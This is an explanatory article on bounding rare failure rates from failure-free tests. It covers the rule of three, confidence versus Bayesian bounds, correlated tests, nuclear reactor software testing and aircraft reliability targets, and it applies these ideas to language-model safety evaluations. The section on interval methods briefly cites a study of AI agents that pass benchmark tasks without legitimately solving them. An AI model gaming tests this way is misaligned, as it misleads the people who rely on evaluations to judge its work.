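# Failure-free testing and bounds on rare failure rates when tests are correlated

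## What a failure-free test measures

Failure-free testing is a way of judging a system's reliability from a run of tests with no failures. Engineers use it for systems that seldom have to act but must not fail when they do, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Researchers apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars and language models. An assessor usually sets the number of tests in advance, and the system must pass every one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes this practice as typical for safety-critical software.

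A system that has passed 3,000 tests out of 3,000 may still fail in use. A system that fails once in 5,000 uses would produce the same clean record more often than not, so it is unsafe to estimate the failure rate as zero by dividing failures by tests. It is more careful to calculate an upper limit. If the tests were independent of one another and resembled real use, a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of tests puts the limit at about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

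### Demands, profiles and oracles

A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a reactor alarm, a mile of driving, or a user's request. A test is a demand that testers simulate or take from real operation. The system *fails* on a demand when it does not do what the demand requires, or does it too late.

What counts as one demand is partly a matter of judgement. Reactor alarms come far apart, so each is naturally a separate demand. A flight control program reads its sensors repeatedly, and each reading closely resembles the one before. For such programs, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) recommend treating a long stretch of readings, perhaps a whole phase of a mission, as a single demand in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual written for the European Space Agency. This choice matters in the example above because 3,000 flights and 3,000 consecutive sensor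 readings could both be called "3,000 tests", but the readings might cover only a few minutes of one flight.

The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands in real use. It must describe how the features of a demand occur together as well as how common each one is. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a hospital program whose patients are 45% male and 10% pregnant. If a test generator picked sex and pregnancy independently, 4.5% of its test patients would be pregnant men.

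The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile. Engineers call it the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. It depends on both the system and how it is used. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. At 1 in 1,000, a service that handles a million requests should expect about a thousand failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluations of language models can miss failures even when the test queries match real use, because deployment often involves orders of magnitude more queries than testing.

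Each test also needs an *oracle*, the engineers' term for whatever decides whether the test passed. It may be a person, a program that compares outputs with a specification, or a language model acting as judge. Oracles sometimes pass failures and sometimes fail correct outputs, so "no failures in 3,000 tests" means that the oracle recognised none. The result can also depend on what the oracle counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the judge sorts each response into one of several categories, and every category except "safe and coherent" counts as a failure. The measured failure rates were particularly sensitive to the boundary between a safe response and a failure to refuse.

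### Why a deterministic program has a failure rate

A program is a fixed set of instructions, but it still has a probability of failing because the demands on it arrive at random. Engineers have traditionally separated "random" failures, such as a worn-out component, from "systematic" ones, which come from design mistakes. Littlewood calls this distinction very misleading. The fault is systematic, in that a program that has failed on some input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. But nobody can say when that input will next turn up, so the failures happen at random.

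For a deterministic program, the failure rate is the combined probability of all the demands that trigger a fault. For example, a program might mishandle two kinds of demand, one that makes up 1 in 2,000 real demands and another that makes up 1 in 100,000. Its failure rate would be 0.0005 + 0.00001 = 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000, and it would pass all of 3,000 independent tests about 22% of the time. Repairing the rarer fault would barely change either figure.

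Faults in real software differ in size even more than this. Littlewood reproduces E. N. Adams's data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A failure-free record is no evidence against faults of that size, though they add very little to the failure rate.

Language models bring in a second source of chance, because the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A single formula covers both kinds of system:

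failure rate = Σ P(d) × f(d)

The sum runs over all possible demands d. P(d) is the probability of the demand in real use, and f(d) is the probability that the system fails when it gets that demand. For a deterministic program f(d) is always 0 or 1, but for a language model it can lie anywhere in between.

Experiments have found both sources of chance. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned the names and numbers in school mathematics problems into variables and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. They scored the majority answer over several runs, which filters out much of the run-to-run randomness. The remaining failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. If users never asked about that fraction, most of those failures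 would disappear without any change to the model.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that safety failures vary randomly between runs with the same prompts and settings. Estimates of the failure probability were near zero with few repeats and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives each prompt its own hidden failure probability, f(d) in the formula, and notes that a finite number of failure-free answers does not show that this probability is zero.

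### Confidence bounds and posterior probabilities

An *upper confidence bound* is a limit on the failure rate that an assessor computes from the test results. A 95% bound comes from a procedure that sets the limit below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. In the running example, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 because a system with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, and a system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less often.

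Before testing, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of giving a correct limit. Afterwards, this particular limit is either correct or not, so it does not follow that the system has a 95% chance of being better than 1 in 1,000. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistake the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and traces it to confusing what is known before the data come in with what is known afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found the mistake in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long experience. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds a condition that matters a great deal for failure-free testing: the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

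The probability that this system is good enough is a *Bayesian posterior probability*. To calculate it, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that reflects what they knew before testing, and updates it on the results. Littlewood and Strigini explain why the prior matters by comparing two programs with the same reliability target, a small, simple one from a competent team and a large one from a company notorious for poor quality. A confidence bound requires the same number of failure-free tests for both, although most people would want more evidence about the second.

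A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every program from either supplier has a failure rate of either 1 in 1,000 (bad) or 1 in 100,000 (good), and that 1% of the careful supplier's programs and 90% of the careless supplier's are bad. One program from each passes 3,000 independent tests, so both have the same 95% bound. The probability that the program is bad drops from 1% to about 0.05% for the careful supplier and from 90% to about 32% for the careless one.

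A Bayesian answer requires someone to defend the prior, and a customer and a supplier may not agree on one. Littlewood and Strigini still generally prefer the Bayesian approach, but they accept confidence bounds as a legitimate way to agree on a pass mark, provided nobody misreads them.

### Independence, and two things called correlation

Both calculations assumed that the tests were *independent*. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If a system has failure rate x and its tests are independent, the next test fails with probability x regardless of the earlier results. The probability of passing all n tests is then (1 − x)ⁿ. Salako and Zhao (2022) start from this expression in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and then relax the independence assumption.

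Whether tests are independent depends on the system and how people test it. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), describes the usual argument for independence, which is that demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively return to the same state between them. Independence is harder to justify for a telephone exchange. Littlewood and Strigini explain that every call changes the exchange's internal records, and that an event in one town can bring a burst of calls to the same place. Testers may still treat calls that are far apart in time as practically independent, but they need some knowledge of the exchange's design to justify this.

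People call tests correlated when they are not independent. They also use the word for something much less harmful, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Harmful correlation would remain even if the failure rate were known exactly. Littlewood and Strigini list several causes. A failure may corrupt stored data that the next run uses. A computer that failed because it was overloaded is probably still overloaded. Inputs that change slowly may enter a region where the program is faulty and stay there for a while. In each case, the chance of a failure right after another failure is higher than the overall rate, perhaps 1 in 2 when the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. Successes cluster as well, so a long run of them is weaker evidence than the same number of independent passes, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 tests is too optimistic.

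The harmless kind of correlation comes only from not knowing the failure rate. Take the careful supplier again. Before testing, the chance that one of its programs fails on a given demand is about 1 in 50,000, averaged over good and bad programs. If the first test fails, the program is then about as likely to be bad as good, and the chance of failure on the second test rises to about 1 in 2,000. The two results look strongly correlated, though neither test affected the other. The first failure changed only what the assessor believed about the program, and someone who already knew its failure rate would have seen no correlation.

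Any Bayesian analysis of independent tests already accounts for this correlation. It does so through the same updating that lowered the probability of a bad program from 1% to 0.05%, so an assessor who then discounted the test record for correlation would be counting the same doubt twice. A confidence bound needs no correction for it either, because the bound has to hold for each possible failure rate separately.

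Which kind of correlation is present can depend on which rate the claim is about. Suppose we run one prompt through a language model 100 times, starting fresh each time. The runs are independent given that prompt's own failure probability, but not given the model's failure rate over all prompts. They share a prompt that may be unusually easy or hard, which makes their correlation the harmful kind for a claim about the model as a whole.

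Real tests depart from the ideal in three main ways. One test can affect the next, as when a failure leaves corrupted data. Tests can come in groups of near-copies, such as twenty rewordings of one request, which tend to pass or fail together. All the tests can also miss the same failures, because the test generator never produces the demands that cause them or because the oracle accepts the wrong answers.

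## The confidence bound for independent tests

### Deriving the rule of three

A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls quickly as p rises. For 3,000 tests, it is about 5% at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and only about 0.25% at 1 in 500. To get an upper confidence bound from a failure-free record, the assessor chooses a small probability α and rules out every failure rate at which the record would have been less likely than α. The bound is the highest rate that remains, where

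(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

The confidence level is 1 − α, so α = 0.05 gives a 95% bound. For 3,000 failure-free tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.000998, or just under 1 in 1,000.

The shortcut comes from taking logarithms of both sides instead, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(α). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

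p ≈ −ln(α)/n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. At 99%, −ln(0.01) is 4.605 and the bound is about 4.6/n, so reaching the same bound takes about 50% more tests. These approximations are always slightly higher than the exact bound, but the difference matters only when there are few tests. With 20 tests, the rule of three gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%, according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). This note for surgeons recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

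The exact formula also gives the number of passes needed to meet a target. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 0.001 with 99% confidence. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 passes 4,602 tests with probability 1.0009% and 4,603 tests with probability 0.9999%. The assessor therefore needs 4,603 passes, the smallest number that brings this probability below 1%. The shortcut gives 4,605.

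The rule's origin is unclear. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for judging drug safety, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The usual reference is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the 1983 article's main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The report is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because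 167 patients given the old agent would all avoid a reaction about 78% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show with 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

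Some systems, such as a program that controls an engine, work continuously and have no separate demands. Their reliability is expressed as a rate λ of failures per hour. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α gives λ = −ln(α)/t, so the shortcut for separate demands is exact for continuous time. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that demonstrating a rate below 0.001 per hour at 99% confidence takes 4,605.17 hours without failure. They add that what happens in the system and its surroundings in one hour must have little effect on later hours.

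### One-sided and two-sided limits

The exact bound is a special case of Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method, which works for any number of failures. Statistical software often returns a different number for the same record because the method has one-sided and two-sided versions.

The one-sided version gives only an upper limit, which is too low at most 5% of the time. The two-sided version also gives a lower limit and splits the 5% between them, so each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) sets out both versions for a numerical experiment with 60 repetitions. If none of the 60 fails, the upper limit is 4.9% in the one-sided version and 6.0% in the two-sided version. For 3,000 tests with no failures, the corresponding limits are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 814.

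The two-sided interval sets aside 2.5% for the chance that its lower limit is too high. That can't happen when the lower limit is 0, but the allowance is still needed because the interval's error rate covers all possible results, including those with several failures, where the lower limit can be wrong. An assessor who planned a two-sided interval but switched to the one-sided limit after seeing no failures would be wrong up to about 6% of the time. A claim that a system is safe enough requires only the upper limit, so the one-sided version is appropriate if the assessor chooses it before testing.

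### Why standard intervals collapse

The most common way to put error bars on a failure rate breaks down when there are no failures. The normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. If p̂ is 0, the square root is 0 too and the interval is [0, 0], whether the system has passed 3 tests or 3,000.

The ordinary bootstrap has the same problem. It draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, recalculates the failure rate for each one, and uses the spread of these rates to measure uncertainty. If every observed result is a pass, every recalculated rate is 0, and so is the spread. Both methods fail here because they estimate uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and a failure-free record has no variation.

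*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes this collapse when comparing versions of a language model. A judge model scores each version's response to the same prompt from 1 to 10. Identical responses get identical scores, so the difference is 0. If the difference is 0 on every draw, the bootstrap and the Student interval (the small-sample counterpart of the normal approximation) both collapse to [0, 0], as if the two versions were certain to score the same on average.

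Zhang and colleagues get a usable limit on the average score difference by treating a mismatch between the two responses as the rare event. After n draws with no mismatch, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a mismatch is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A mismatch can change the score by at most 9 points, so the average difference is at most 9 times that limit. After 64 matching draws, the true average difference could be as large as 0.504 points. Lowering that bound to 0.05 points would take 663 matching draws.

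For rare events, the collapse makes these intervals wrong most of the time. *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026) simulated 20,000 samples of 1,000 observations each, with an event probability of 1 in 2,000. About 60% of the samples contained no event, and in all of those the Wald and bootstrap upper limits were 0. As a result, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 39.5% of the time.

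Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a much smaller shortfall. In their simulated evaluations with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so very few of their simulated models had failure rates near 0. Their average is therefore weak evidence of how well these intervals work for systems that almost never fail.

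Several other intervals have a positive upper limit even when no test fails. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass benchmark tasks without legitimately solving them, uses the Wilson interval because many of its observed rates are close to 0. With no failures in n tests, the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval is about 3.8/n. The one-sided 95% limit, about 2.7/n, is too low because a system with that failure rate would pass every test about 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% the assessor meant to allow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the bootstrap by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For a large failure-free sample, this puts the upper limit at about 3/n, close to the exact bound.

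### The Bayesian counterpart

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, and the simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability density of each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the failure rate is no higher than some value b is the share of the area under this curve that lies to the left of b:

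P(p ≤ b) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

This is the formula for the confidence bound with one extra test. For 3,000 passes and b = 0.001, it gives 95.03%. To be 99% sure of a rate below 0.001, the Bayesian needs 4,602 passes instead of 4,603. Winkler and colleagues credit Jovanovic and Levy (1997) with the matching rule of thumb, 3/(n + 1). Jovanovic and Levy also allowed priors that favour low failure rates, with a parameter b (not the b above) of 1 or more. For these priors, the limit is about 3/(n + b), so a prior with b = 1,000 has about the same effect as 1,000 extra passes.

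Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures, despite the close match between the two formulas. The uniform prior puts half of its probability on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent or a reactor protection system. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different limits. For the 167 patients, the uniform prior gives a 95% limit of 1.8%, while the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 1.1%. Priors with still more weight near 0 and 1 can bring the limit as close to 0 as one likes.

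Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what the assessor knows. In their example, the assessor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one (0.15%) and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, to these two judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

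Much of that reduction comes from the shape of the fitted distribution. Before any patient has received the agent, it gives a probability of about two-thirds that the risk is below one in a million, although the assessor never said so. Other distributions would fit the same two judgements and give higher limits, so some safety assessors prefer conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs.

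Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 4,333 for the false-positive rate. At that rate, the probability that she had the disorder would be below 2%. They preferred an average over the plausible rates, 1 in 14,000, which gives a probability of about 5%. A high limit is cautious when estimating how often a test gives false alarms, but here it made the disorder seem less likely.

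Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk after n trials without an event. In one example, a hospital had 2 complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, changed its procedure, and then had none in 125. Their formula puts the new risk at 0.32%, and they take the drop from 0.4% as a sign of improvement. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, which doesn't support that conclusion. The rule of three seems the better guide here, because at the old rate a run of 125 insertions would have no complications about 61% of the time.

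### When a test fails

Everything so far assumes that the system passes every test. Littlewood and Wright studied what should happen when it fails one, using the case of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility had offered to show the regulator that the software's failure rate was below 0.001, and the agreed test was 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, somewhat more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. If a failure occurred, the utility would have to find and remove the fault, because the regulator would not accept software with a known fault regardless of the statistics. It was unclear how long a test the repaired software should then have to pass.

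One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and restart the test count from zero. This discards the earlier passes, but it also discards the failure, which is evidence about the quality of the software and its developers. A failure on the third demand ought to worry a regulator more than a failure on the four-thousandth. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Software with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests. If its developers could try five times, with repairs that left the failure rate unchanged, it would have almost a 5% chance of passing at least once.

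Littlewood and Wright propose instead to keep counting all the demands and all the failures. Their first rule keeps the original target, 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.001, and starts from a uniform prior. The software must complete 4,602 demands if it never fails, or 6,635 in total if it fails once. The length of the second test therefore depends on when the failure occurred. After a failure on the first demand, the software must pass another 6,634, but after a failure on demand 4,602, it must pass only another 2,033. The second test is longer than the 4,602 demands originally required only if the failure comes before demand 2,033.

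Littlewood and Wright were dissatisfied with a rule under which a failed test can lead to an easier one. They also thought the target was wrong for a safety-critical system. Being 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the target doesn't account for how much higher it might be. The regulator and the utility want to know how likely the system is to work when they need it. The second rule therefore sets a minimum probability that the system will handle a given number of future demands without failing.

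The version of the second rule chosen for the comparison also starts at 4,602 demands and requires a probability of about 99% that the next 46 demands will all succeed.

| Failures so far | Total demands needed, first rule | Total demands needed, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the second rule, each failure adds about 4,627 demands to the total. With a uniform prior, the average failure rate after j failures in N demands is (j + 1)/(N + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so it takes about twice as many demands to bring the average back down. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the second test is slightly longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright prove that this holds whenever the target covers more than one future demand, and recommend the second rule for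 safety-critical systems.

The order of the tests can also matter. In the reactor case, running the demands in batches was convenient, with one batch for each type of accident, such as a pipe break. The first failure in a batched sequence can't be treated as the first failure in a random one, so testers have to finish the whole set before they count failures. If they find one failure in a completed set of 4,602, they have to run another 2,033 demands under the first rule, or 4,627 under the second.

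Both rules treat the failure rate as unchanged by the repair. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright defend it on the grounds that removing the fault may have reduced the failure rate very little. The assumption is optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault. They admit that their model leaves out this possibility and that no test length calculated from it can allow for a bad repair.

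An assessor who counts passes from before a repair therefore needs some reason to believe that the repair did no harm. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say one might reasonably find this too harsh, because small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically. They propose that the assessor state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and limit that probability according to how often similar repairs have made similar systems less reliable. The old version's record then counts as evidence for the new one, but that probability limits how much.

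## How much failure-free testing a safety target requires

### The numbers for IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) by how reliable they must be. Each level sets a maximum failure rate, measured per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as shutting down a reactor, and per hour for functions that work continuously. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how much failure-free operation each target requires if the demands are independent. A target of 10⁻ˣ requires about 3 × 10ˣ failure-free demands (or hours) for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%.

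| Level | Failures per demand, below | Passes needed (95% / 99%) | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed (95% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million |

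Testers can often reach the per-demand numbers, but the hourly numbers are much harder. At 95% confidence, a single copy of the system would have to run for 34 years to show that it meets the lowest level and 34,000 years to show that it meets the highest.

A system that just meets its target has only a 5% chance of passing the 95% test. If its failure rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%, and at a hundredth it is 97%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a system whose failure rate is at most a tenth of the target.

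The standard recommends methods of developing software instead of requiring anyone to show by testing that the software reaches these rates. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated the rate to an assessor, though they think this should be routine.

Some developers try to meet the target with operating records they already have. Typically, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use the system at SIL 3, which requires 30 million such hours at 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim. Because an operating system carries information forward over time, they count everything between switching it on and switching it off as a single input. The new use would have to produce the same long inputs with the same frequencies, and they can't see how anyone could show that. The method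 suits reactor protection better because the demands are short and separate.

### Testing the Sizewell B reactor software

The unnamed reactor in Littlewood and Wright's example of 5,000 simulated demands appears, from its details, to be Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Littlewood gives the required failure rate for its primary protection software as 0.001 per demand. The target was this modest because the reactor had other defences. A minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1989) that the design included a secondary system that used no computers.

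Each simulated demand was a series of sensor readings that required the software to shut down the reactor and keep it safe. To generate a demand, the testers first drew a type of accident at random, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then its details, such as the size and location of the break. The probabilities at both stages were meant to match real operation. Serious pipe breaks are so rare that these probabilities must have rested largely on engineering judgement. The utility and the regulator agreed that the utility's simulator could produce representative readings.

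The two sides also agreed that they could always tell whether the software had responded correctly to a demand. This was a strong assumption for a test that allows no failures, because one mistaken verdict in 5,000 could reverse the result.

Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe plans to run the tests on a representative set of equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The full protection system had four divisions and acted if at least two of them voted to, but the testers had only one division. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System*, show that a test of one division counts as much as a test of the whole system if all four run the same software, because they then share the same faults. If each runs different software, the same bound takes a third more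 tests, spread evenly over the four. Both results assume that the voting works.

The statistical test was not part of the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official UK study group, says the regulator did not consider any method of demonstrating a failure rate by running the software proven enough to be decisive. The regulator also wanted evidence from independent checks of the code, the specification and the development process.

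### Later nuclear tests

The number of tests was disputed for a later reactor design, the UK EPR, which is used at Hinkley Point C. EDF and AREVA, the companies behind it, proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and suggested investigating another 50,000 on a simulator as research. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* (2011) restated the regulator's expectation of 50,000 tests. At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000, and 50,000 support at most about 1 in 10,000.

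According to EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011), each test must last long enough for the simulated accident to reach the point where the system should have acted, and for the system to settle afterwards. Otherwise, digital filters and other functions can carry the effects of one test into the next and make the results dependent. At Sizewell B, engineers had to alter the time delays in the test equipment to finish in a reasonable time. If each test took five minutes, 5,000 tests would take about 17 days of continuous running and 50,000 would take nearly six months. Testing new versions of the software also takes time, and the companies planned to argue on qualitative grounds that these would need fewer tests.

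Many nuclear devices have easier targets. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes tests at EDF Energy of relays that protect gas circulator motors. The tests showed with high confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 100, and they cost about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more.

Another example involved a detector and an alarm unit in sequence. The detector had to react when a strain reading changed by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. The testers could not run many tests on the pair, so they ran about 3,000 on the alarm unit and more than 3,000 on the detector, each lasting about a minute. At first the detector missed some changes just beyond the threshold because an undocumented feature rounded its time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. The engineers changed the configuration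 and ran a new set of tests without a failure.

This was the restart from zero that Littlewood and Wright criticise, but the tests left a wide margin. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 3,000 representative passes on each device put the 95% bound for the pair at about 1 in 1,000, against a target of 1 in 100. The tests also exposed a fault that the manufacturer's documents didn't mention, and finding it was arguably more useful than the bound.

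### One failure in a billion missions

Targets for aircraft are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure during a 10-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. A test that ran until the first failure would last about 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of such an expensive system, and with 10 the test would last about 114,000 years on average.

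These are average waiting times for a single failure, and one failure is little evidence about the rate. A failure-free test would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

*Reliability-growth models* might require less testing than a fresh failure-free run because they account for the improvement from repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue, and the model uses the pattern of failures so far to predict the failure rate after the latest repair.

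Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how many repairs a program would need to reach a safety target. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to about 0.08% over the first six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, and its slope implies that each repair cuts the failure rate by about three quarters. A flight control system that reads its inputs 10 times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a 10-hour mission, so a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per mission allows a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs.

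The last few bugs are the hardest to find. Under the model, the 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The first program's model therefore reduces the 1.1 million years of testing by about two-thirds, and only if a pattern seen in six bugs holds for the next seventeen.

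The expected time to a failure in testing depends heavily on how often the system has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, that time falls from 1.1 million years for a system with 10 inputs a second to 1.3 years for one with a single input a day, and to 16 days for one with a single input a month. Testers can therefore do much more for reactor protection than for flight control. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. The tests at EDF Energy, which took a minute each, support this warning.

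Fast simulation weakens the argument that testing would take too long. If 10,000 simulated copies each ran a thousand times faster than real time, they would complete the 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours in about four months. But the flights would be simulated, so to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ for real flights, the simulator would have to reproduce dangerous conditions that arise only once in hundreds of millions of missions, including those its designers had never seen.

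### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They also considered other evidence, including experience with similar products, the quality of the development process, the use of redundant versions, and formal proof. They concluded that such evidence can strengthen a modest claim but, even combined, could not justify one near 10⁻⁹.

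In a Bayesian analysis, a prior that favours low failure rates can act like extra failure-free testing, as in the example of the contrast agent. A year of testing one copy provides 8,760 of the 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours that the aircraft target requires. The prior would have to provide almost all the rest, so an assessor who accepted the claim after the test must have been almost as ready to accept it before.

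Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. If two separately written programs each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 in 100 million. But programmers may make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest parts of a task. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't establish independence at these levels, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Littlewood and colleagues call claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence "not believable".

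A formal proof can rule out whole classes of error without testing, but it shows only that a program meets its specification. It doesn't catch mistakes in the specification itself, and Littlewood and colleagues regard errors at that early stage as generally the most serious. Evidence about the development process is even harder to quantify, because nobody knows how much a given practice lowers the failure rate of a particular program.

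For modest targets, testing and analysis work better together. Testing checks the finished system without relying on an account of how it works, while analysis can find faults that a few thousand random demands would miss. Ladkin and Littlewood say that neither statistical evidence nor knowledge of a program's internal workings is usually enough alone. Littlewood and colleagues report that no one in the UK nuclear industry could claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ for software, and they advise that safety cases should not depend on a lower rate. A designer who needs a more reliable system can add a simple backup that uses different technology, as at Sizewell B.

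### Failure-free miles for self-driving cars

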